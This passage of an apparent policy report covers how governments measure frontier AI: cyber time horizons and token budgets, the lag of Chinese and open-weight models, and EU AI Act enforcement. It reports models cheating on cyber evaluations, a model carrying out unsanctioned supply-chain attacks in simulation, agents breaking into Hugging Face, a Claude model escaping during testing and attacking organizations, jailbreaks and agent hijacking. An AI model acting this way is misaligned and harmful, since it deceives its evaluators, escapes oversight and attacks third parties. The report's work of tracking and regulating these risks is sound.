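| Lyptus Research | Cyber | 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

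The starting date probably explains part of AISI's revision. Lyptus also gets a much shorter doubling time when it leaves out the early years, as one would expect if progress sped up around 2024. The agreement between the groups is reassuring, but their results are not fully independent because all three use METR's method and share its weaknesses. AISI also tested whether its result depended on any single model by leaving out one at a time, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

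Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then went well above the new trend. On expert-level cyber tasks, where no model had succeeded before 2025, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. GPT-5.4 had scored 52.4%. AISI said in May that it couldn't tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

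It was hard to tell partly because the suite had too few difficult tasks. Only six took a human expert eight hours or more, and the longest took 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once the testers removed a limit on computing. When a model solves every task, testers can tell that its horizon is long but can't measure it precisely.

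### How the computing budget changes the trend

AISI had set that limit at 2.5 million tokens per task to compare models over time. Without it, success rates were so high that staff couldn't calculate a horizon. The limit is low compared with the 100 million tokens AISI allows in its cyber ranges, where it thinks even more would probably help.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in mid-2026, measured how much the limit had lowered horizon estimates. Staff gave models different token budgets on the same tasks and recalculated their 80% horizons. For one recent model, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from about 40 minutes to about four hours. At the frontier, the horizon rose from roughly two hours to 14. That sevenfold increase is 2.8 doublings, or 13 months of progress at one doubling every 4.7 months.

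A fixed token budget distorts the trend because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a job that takes a person one minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A cap stops models first on the longest tasks, which are the ones that would extend the horizon. Newer models also make better use of a large budget than older ones. As a result, the trend for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the doubling time at the smaller budget was still 4.7 months, it would be about 2.9 months at the larger one.

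The new horizons appear to be rough estimates. The 14-hour figure is longer than the longest task in the suite as AISI described it in May, so it probably depends on extending the fitted curve past the data. The two-hour figure is hard to reconcile with Mythos Preview's perfect record on the eight-hour tasks under the same limit. Either models still fail enough of the shorter tasks to pull the curve down, or the figure comes from a line fitted through several models rather than from the latest one. AISI also acknowledges that the time a task takes humans is an imperfect guide to how difficult it is for AI.

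AISI now tests models at several budgets and reports how performance changes between them. This is better than a single capped score, though harder to summarise for ministers in one number. Results at larger budgets usually matter more for assessing risk, because token prices tend to fall and a serious attacker can afford to spend more than a standard test allows.

### Testing whole attacks

Cyber ranges offer longer tasks, but the AI Security Institute has too few of them to calculate time horizons. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten attempts and completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. After testing Mythos Preview,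 the institute warned that ranges without defenses would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models or show trends.

AISI therefore spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On December 1, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt, while two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had succeeded in all 11 and all 12 of their completed runs, respectively. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said his team had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer", as quoted in Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

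Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence of ability, since a model with a true success rate below about 78% would succeed in all 12 less than 5% of the time. They are much weaker evidence about the rate of progress. The success rate on the range went from 0% to 100% between one model and the next, which shows that models crossed a threshold but not how far past it they are. The two models that solved the range still differ in time and cost. Constantin gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, against 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI could build a useful trend from measures like these after success rates reach 100%.

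The test was still easier than a real attack. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public would not get the same results.

Cheating is a more general problem for the cyber series. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If newer models cheat more often or more skillfully and the testers don't catch it, some of the apparent growth in skill is due to cheating.

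### Other domains, and the second edition

AISI has published many studies on other subjects in 2026, but most do not extend the 2025 charts. In February it announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This makes hours of expert effort a less useful measure of safety, because an attacker with the right software may need far fewer. In April it found that how people phrase questions affects how sycophantic models are, and in June it introduced a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask.

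One September study found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. The AI Security Institute has also tracked how far open-weight models trail the frontier, and put the gap at four to seven months for cyber skills. October's posts on biology covered whether coding agents can rebuild specialist AI tools from limited published information, and whether filtering training data makes open-weight protein models safer. The filtering worked, but someone might be able to undo it with further training.

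*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) reported that many of the properties that help people catch AI agents misbehaving are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

AISI said in 2025 that it aimed to publish the Frontier AI Trends Report regularly, but no second edition appears to have come out. None of the posts listed on AISI's blog in late November 2026 announced one, and on December 2 its website was still promoting the first. The report's charts for biology, self-replication and safeguards therefore end with models released by October 2025, before Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 or either version of GPT-6 Astra.

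## Measuring how far rival and open models lag

Officials also measure how many months Chinese and open-weight models trail the frontier, because a trend line for the best models doesn't show how long a rival will need to match them, or how soon anyone will be able to download something equally capable. In May 2026 CAISI (2026), as the American center was then called, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. The developer's own results implied about two months. Both sets of scores may be accurate, because the two organizations used different tests.

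### Turning scores into months

Testers first give the same tasks to many models, old and new. They can't just average the results, because some tasks are much harder than others and few models have attempted all of them. CAISI gets around this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question at the same time. In CAISI's version, the chance that model $i$ solves task $j$ is

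$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $\delta_j$ is the task's difficulty. Software finds the values that best fit all the results. A model has a 50% chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability.

CAISI scores models' ability on a scale where every 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. It gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. That difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving.

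The last step is to find the date when a leading model first reached the score of the model under study. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6 on an index published by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 that November. Gemini 3 Pro was the first of the two to reach Kimi's level, which gives a lag of five months. But GPT-5 is slightly closer in score, and matching Kimi with it gives a lag of more than eight months. Using a straight line between the two American models to estimate when Kimi's score was reached gives just under seven months.

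Measurement error makes the answer even less certain. Epoch's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, and the upper end is about as high as the best American model's score that month. Epoch therefore resamples its test results many times and counts an open-weight model as catching up with an older leading model if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. By that generous rule, the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. If Epoch required the higher score outright, the average would be six months.

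A simpler method, which needs no common scale, is to pick a score on one test and count the months between the first closed model to pass it and the first open one. *How far behind are open models?* gives an example in which DeepSeek R1 passed a threshold 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview. However, the first model to pass a threshold has often done so partly by luck, and closed models get more chances at a lucky score if testers run more of them than open models.

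The choice of tests can matter more than any of this. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), measured how far Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K3, trailed the US frontier on two indexes just after its announcement in July 2026. It was about 1.5 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, a popular ranking that gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. It was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index, based on a preliminary score that the blogger calculated. Kimi K3 is very good at coding, but it still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old, at hard mathematics.

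All these lags describe the past. A minister who asks how long a lead will last needs a forecast of when the rival will reach *today's* frontier, and that gap can differ greatly from the measured lag. On the same index, scaling01 expected Chinese models to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its launch.

### American assessments of Chinese models

CAISI does this work on presidential instructions. America's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results, as CAISI explained when it released its first assessment in September 2025. More broadly, it must assess foreign models and international competition, track the adoption of foreign AI, and look for security flaws and malign influence in "adversary" systems.

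In a September 2025 evaluation, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. The best American model scored highest on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cyber. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, GPT-5 scored 73.5% and V3.1 scored 40%. The gap was much smaller on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, where GPT-5 scored 86.9% and V3.1 scored 79.3%.

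CAISI also tested the models' security. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey hidden instructions from an attacker. CAISI did not convert these results into a lag in months.

**Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025.** CAISI ran eight capability benchmarks and found Moonshot's model the most capable from China so far, but still behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 on agentic cyber and software tasks. It called the model only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. This description understates CAISI's own results. Kimi K2 Thinking did no better than V3.1 on Cybench, but it scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench, another cyber test, compared with V3.1's 36.7%. On one of the two mathematics tests it scored 93.1%,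 the highest of any model in the comparison, including GPT-5. CAISI again gave no estimate of the lag. On Epoch's index, the model scored slightly below OpenAI's o3, which was almost seven months older.

**DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026.** CAISI found that the model lagged by eight months. It tested the model on nine benchmarks in five subjects and found it about level with GPT-5. DeepSeek had reported results close to those of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, models that were then about two months old.

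The result depends heavily on which subjects are counted. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on all three mathematics tests and beat Opus 4.6, so the mathematics results alone would put it less than three months behind. But on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, it scored 44%, against 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5. On the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, also from a set that developers can't download, the three models scored 46%, 63% and 79% respectively.

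CAISI gave the five subjects equal weight, which is a natural choice but not one the statistical method requires. It had only one test each for cyber and abstract reasoning, so two tests on which DeepSeek did badly carried about 40% of the weight in its overall score. CAISI also estimated the 32% cyber result from a subset of the tasks.

**GLM-5.2, July 2026.** CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) called this model from the Beijing company Z.ai probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. CAISI judged it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in cyber to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. These are some of the scores, in percent:

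| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (cyber) | 21.4 | Not tested | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 39.3 | 32 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (software) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

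Outside cyber, the two Chinese models score within about two points of each other on all seven tests. Yet CAISI matched one with GPT-5 and the other with GPT-5.2, which came out four months apart. CAISI also dropped abstract reasoning from the suite between the two evaluations. The fall in the estimated lag from eight months to six is weak evidence that China is catching up, since some of it may come from the change of tests and one model's lead in cyber.

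GLM-5.2's safeguards were mixed. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused when CAISI asked it to develop exploits as an agent. None of the publicly known agent-hijacking attacks worked on it.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to release its weights by July 27. The British and American centers published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on July 23. They ran only a few cyber tests because of how the model was hosted at the time.

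The first was ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. A model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, and earns credit for milestones such as crashing the program or writing to its memory. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious milestone, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. The most capable models reached it in an average of 20 of the 41 cases.

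The second test was The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached 28.5. These averages probably understate the gap, since the later steps need longer action sequences and more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six and seven. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The agencies concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gave it initial access.

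They did not give a lag in months, and their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 rests on ExploitBench alone. But Kimi K3 was at least three months behind, because Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, had already scored 57.2% on ExploitBench in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report. GLM-5.2's score rose by almost three points between the two publications, so the two sets of scores aren't perfectly comparable.

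### Britain's estimate for open-weight models

The British institute is concerned more with how much time defenders have than with who is ahead. A developer can monitor users, block them and withdraw a model only while it keeps the weights private. The lag of open models behind closed ones is therefore roughly the time that hospitals and banks have to prepare before attackers can get today's best cyber capabilities without safeguards.

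UK AISI published its first study of this lag, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. It found that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025. In December 2025, AISI had cited outside data for a gap of four to eight months. In June 2026, Andrew Strait, a senior official there, put the gap at five to seven months (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*).

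The four-month and seven-month lags come from two kinds of test. Staff gave each model five attempts at 70 narrow cyber tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, a longer task with 100 million tokens per run, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. One would expect this larger lag if open-weight models are worse at sustaining a plan. But UK AISI treats its few ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks, and couldn't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked cyber skill or because it lost track of the task.

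The headline range leaves out a worse result for DeepSeek. On The Last Ones, its V4 Pro model fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not at the cyber frontier even then. V4 Pro therefore lagged the frontier by more than seven months on that test.

Lower prices may partly make up for the lag. At advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run, although extra attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds.

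The gap has probably not kept narrowing. The models that matched GLM-5.2 all came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Open developers still had to reproduce the jump in cyber skill those two models made. UK AISI warned that its result did not predict whether they would, and planned to test Kimi K3 in the same way once the weights were public. Its blog listed no such study by late October. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's separate cyber index. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

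### Why British and American figures differ

CAISI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro lags by eight months, while the British institute estimates five months on narrow tasks. Most of the difference probably comes from the subject matter. CAISI compared Chinese models with American ones across five subjects, while the British institute compared open-weight models with closed ones in cyber alone. Because the leading open-weight models are Chinese, the two centers often test the same models for different reasons.

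When both centers measured the same thing, they agreed. They used different tasks, but each found that GLM-5.2's cyber skills matched those of Opus 4.6. This is probably the best evidence that either center's method works, though it covers only one model.

Differences in method could still move the figures by a month or two. CAISI fits a trend line through each country's record-holding models, which smooths out the jumps between releases. The British institute pairs each model with a similar older one, so its lags depend on when developers released their models. CAISI allowed a million tokens on its hacking exercises and counted only a small fraction of repeated input, so its limit isn't directly comparable with the British 2.5 million. Token limits seem to matter less here than for time horizons, because the British matches stayed the same when staff raised the limit to 50 million.

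### Does CAISI choose flattering comparisons?

CAISI's job of advancing American leadership in AI gives it a motive to choose tests that American models win. Commerce Secretary Lutnick did little to dispel the suspicion that it does so when he announced the first DeepSeek assessment with the words "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous.

Some of CAISI's choices favor the American side. The center has special access to American developers' models through voluntary agreements, and has had such access since at least 2024, when it and the British institute tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In the GLM-5.2 capability tests, CAISI turned off the American models' outer safeguards so that they would refuse less and score higher. In the safeguard tests, it turned them back on and compared the results with a Chinese model that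 had no outer safeguards. Both decisions are defensible, since turning the safeguards off measures maximum ability and turning them on matches how people would run each model. But an ordinary customer can't buy an American model with both the higher scores and the better protection.

The tests of political bias are more one-sided. CAISI measured how often models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's narratives but reported no equivalent measure for any other government. That fits its instructions to look for foreign influence, but the tests can't show whether American models are also slanted.

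The capability tests look much fairer. CAISI chose the set of tests for DeepSeek V4 Pro before seeing the results, and published its formula, token limits and scores by model. It ran the Chinese models on the developers' recommended settings and reproduced some of their published scores to check for mistakes. For GLM-5.2, it used Z.ai's prompt on the mathematics tests; scores were 5% to 10% lower without it.

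CAISI has also published results unfavorable to American models. In 2025 it found that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but by May 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model in that comparison because CAISI had excluded those that were much weaker or much more expensive per token.

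Outside estimates are a better check on CAISI than its own good conduct. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. At the low end, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used the Artificial Analysis index to put GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older.

| Measured by | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
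| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, four subjects | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, early 2026 | 4, or 6 on a stricter rule |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2, Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 |

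CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag is at the high end, but only a month above Epoch AI's long-run average. The private tests that raise CAISI's estimate are probably a strength, because developers can't tune their models to questions they haven't seen. Epoch says that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, and that its own four-month estimate may therefore be too low.

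Reports that the US and China are almost level usually give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cites a 2.7% gap from Stanford University's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3%. These figures are consistent with a lag of several months. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are only about 5% apart on Epoch's index, yet OpenAI took more than eight months to get from one to the other.

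Selective publication is harder to rule out than biased testing. CAISI halted research publications in June 2026 but still released its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, and it does not appear to have published a comparable assessment of an American model since 2025. Readers therefore learn about the weaknesses of American models mainly when CAISI compares other models with them. CAISI could settle much of the argument about the lag by publishing every model's result on every task, without revealing the private questions. Anyone could then weight the tasks differently and see whether the estimated lag changes from eight months to five or ten.

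## The EU's legal duty to watch and warn

The British and American centers can test a model because its developer agrees. In the EU, monitoring is part of enforcing a law. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models, test the models itself and, in extreme cases, have them removed from the market. A panel of 60 independent experts can also send the Commission a qualified alert about a model. The panel does not appear to have issued an alert publicly, and the Commission began its first enforcement work without one.

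### Which models the law singles out

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68* defines the AI Office as the Commission's function of contributing to the "implementation, monitoring and supervision" of AI, so it is not an independent agency. The Act places its heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". Such risks come from the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, significantly affect the EU market, and can spread widely through the products that other firms build on a model.

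A model can enter this class in two ways, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. It may have high-impact capabilities, which officials judge with benchmarks and other technical tools. Or the Commission may decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

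A common rule of thumb for training compute is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in the model and $D$ is the number of tokens in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it would take $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ and be over it. The developer does this sum itself. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, as the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* page explains.

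The threshold is useful because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts. But it measures the computing used to train a model rather than the model's abilities. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a quarter, a model that once took $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations would take $5 \times 10^{24}$ and fall outside the presumption while being just as dangerous. Legislators foresaw this and required the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, mentioning better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. This is probably the closest the Act comes to a duty to monitor trends in the technology, since officials can't know that a threshold is out of date unless somebody is tracking those trends. The figure was still $10^{25}$ in the consolidated text of July 27, 2026.

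Once a model is in the class, its developer must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

### What the Commission can do to a developer

The Commission's mildest power is to request information. It can ask a developer for the records the developer has to keep and any other information needed to check compliance, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act (*Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*). It can also make such a request when the scientific panel asks it to.

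The AI Office can then test the model. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* gives two reasons for doing so: the documents were not enough to judge compliance, or officials want to investigate systemic risks, "in particular following a qualified alert". The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures* sets out the strongest powers. The Commission can request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can request risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. Oddly, a request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model only has to meet the general condition that any measure be necessary and appropriate. In practice, the Commission would surely want test results before trying to recall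 a model that millions of people use.

Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that fines can reach 3% of global turnover, or $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in sales.

### How a qualified alert works

Only the panel can issue a qualified alert. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure and lets any member prepare an alert at any time on their own initiative.

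According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel can issue an alert only if it has reason to suspect that a model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for systemic risk. Suspicion is a low standard of proof, but the risk has to come from a particular model.

The alert must give a point of contact at the developer, the relevant facts, the panel's reasons and anything else the panel considers relevant. The panel doesn't have to estimate how likely the harm is or how bad it would be.

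A majority of all members then has to approve it, which means 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The panel's rules of procedure must also cover voting by "silence procedure", in which members who don't object by a deadline normally count as agreeing. That could make a quick vote much easier to win.

The AI Office receives the alert through a secure channel and has two weeks to decide whether to use any of its powers. If it wants to act, it must first inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, and the panel's secretariat appoints three members to advise on the measures. Otherwise, it closes the alert. Officials must give reasons if they refuse the panel's request for a developer's documents, but the regulation doesn't require them to give reasons for closing an alert.

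The two-week limit is also flexible. The AI Office can ask the panel for more information at any time before it decides, and the alert then counts as incomplete until the panel replies.

| What panel members want | Support they need | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| A hearing with outside parties | 3 members | The chair may ask the secretariat to organize one |
| A developer's documents | 20 of 60 members, and a rapporteur | The AI Office agrees or refuses within two weeks |
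| A qualified alert | 31 of 60 members | The AI Office acts or closes it within two weeks |

Access to documents is the weakest part of the procedure. Only a rapporteur, the member in charge of a task, can request them, and officials appoint rapporteurs. A member who starts work on an alert alone therefore needs the AI Office's cooperation both to become rapporteur and to get the request approved. If the documents arrive, only the rapporteur and the other members officially working on the task, normally two, may read them. The other 57 members would apparently have to vote on the alert without seeing the confidential evidence.

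### A hypothetical alert

Suppose a company sells a model called Alder in the EU. (The model, dates and results are invented.) Training Alder took $8 \times 10^{24}$ operations, so the company has not notified the Commission. On January 11, a cyber security specialist on the panel reads test results in which Alder completes an attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts, about as often as models already in the systemic-risk class. That week, hospitals in two member states report break-ins, and investigators find that the attackers used Alder.

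The specialist should put both grounds in the alert, because they trigger different powers. The break-ins point to a concrete risk in Europe, and the test results are a reason to put Alder in the systemic-risk class even though its training used little computing. The AI Office can investigate systemic risks only in models in that class, so the Commission would have to designate Alder before testing it for such risks.

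The specialist would like to see the company's own safety tests, but getting them would take the support of 20 members, up to two weeks at the AI Office and then however long the company needs to reply. Since the panel only has to show reason to suspect a risk, it would probably do better to send the alert based on public evidence and let the AI Office demand the documents afterward.

A draft goes to the members on January 29, and they vote on February 12. If 45 members vote and 28 are in favor, the alert fails despite 62% support, because 28 is less than half of the 60 members. If 38 vote in favor, the alert passes and the AI Office has until February 26. If the office asks on February 20 how the testers set up the simulated network, and the specialist answers on March 2, the deadline moves to March 16.

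By then, nine weeks have passed since the first evidence. At AISI's faster doubling time, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would have grown by about a third in that time.

The Commission then designates Alder, demands the company's test records and runs its own evaluation, perhaps with panel members among the testers. The evaluation confirms that simple jailbreaks defeat the safeguards. The Commission requests stronger ones and can seek to restrict or recall Alder if the company does too little. A recall would stop sales in Europe within days. If Alder were an open-weight model, a recall would not reach the copies people had already downloaded.

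### Who sits on the panel

The European Commission invited applications in June 2025 and named the panel on June 1, 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The Commission's enforcement powers began two months later. Members serve for two years and can be reappointed.

The Commission appointed 60 experts to the panel, the most the regulation allows. It had to choose between one and three from each country in the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU countries, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, provided that suitable people applied. At least four-fifths of the panel must come from the EEA. The published list of members includes experts from all 27 EU countries and 11 from outside the EEA, just under the limit of 12. Those 11 include Yoshua Bengio of Canada, a pioneer of modern AI.

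The country quotas make the panel more legitimate across Europe, but they must have reduced its expertise, because specialists in testing frontier models are rare and live in only a few countries. The Commission lessened the problem by filling most of the places open to outsiders and by choosing people who cover subjects such as capability evaluation, offensive cyber risks and the measurement of computing power. The European Commission says most members work in academia, and others come from public bodies, independent research organizations or civil society.

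The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, from Ireland, as chair and Nicolas Moës, from Belgium, as vice-chair. Under the regulation, the panel recommends candidates for these posts by majority vote, and the Commission appoints them.

No member may work for an AI developer during the term, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Members also declare any interest that people might reasonably see as compromising, including relevant facts about close relatives, and the secretariat has to publish the declarations. The AI Office can dismiss anyone who breaks the rules. The rules are fairly strict about current ties to developers, but they don't require a gap between working for a developer and joining the panel. Officials also have to judge which contracts "could affect" a member's independence, which may be difficult when an expert's employer does paid work for developers.

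### The panel's first months

The first real test came from two sets of incidents in summer 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told developers on September 11 to "get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could recall models.

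The panel held a special meeting on October 9 with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They discussed the loss-of-control incidents and two developments that could make them worse. One concerned monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing and why. The other was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. The meeting came about eleven weeks after the Hugging Face break-in became public. That is slow for an emergency, though the panel was new and the Commission had only gained its powers in August.

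In mid-October Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information. The office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. The panel has since added its own questions. The companies had to describe every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed as a result, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

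So the panel has influenced enforcement without a formal alert. In this case an alert would have added little, because the incidents were already front-page news and the Commission can request information on its own initiative. Alerts will probably matter more for risks that specialists notice before journalists do, or that officials would prefer to ignore.

Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

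It is unclear whether the law covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, and Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether it applies to escapes during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Act does not apply, the Commission's powers are weakest in the laboratories where the most worrying behavior of 2026 took place, a gap that also exists in the British testing agreements.

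No qualified alert appears to be public, and the Commission's page for the panel, last updated on November 5, lists no alerts or opinions. At its first in-person meeting, on November 23, the panel was still deciding the scope of its initial work on evaluations, cyber attacks, manipulation, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. It is therefore unlikely to have finished a major opinion by then.

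The absence of a public alert is only weak evidence that the panel has never sent one. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except for business secrets and matters that involve the EU's strategic interests, but the regulation doesn't list alerts among the documents to publish. So the AI Office could receive and close an alert without telling anyone outside the official bodies.

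### The EU's own assessments

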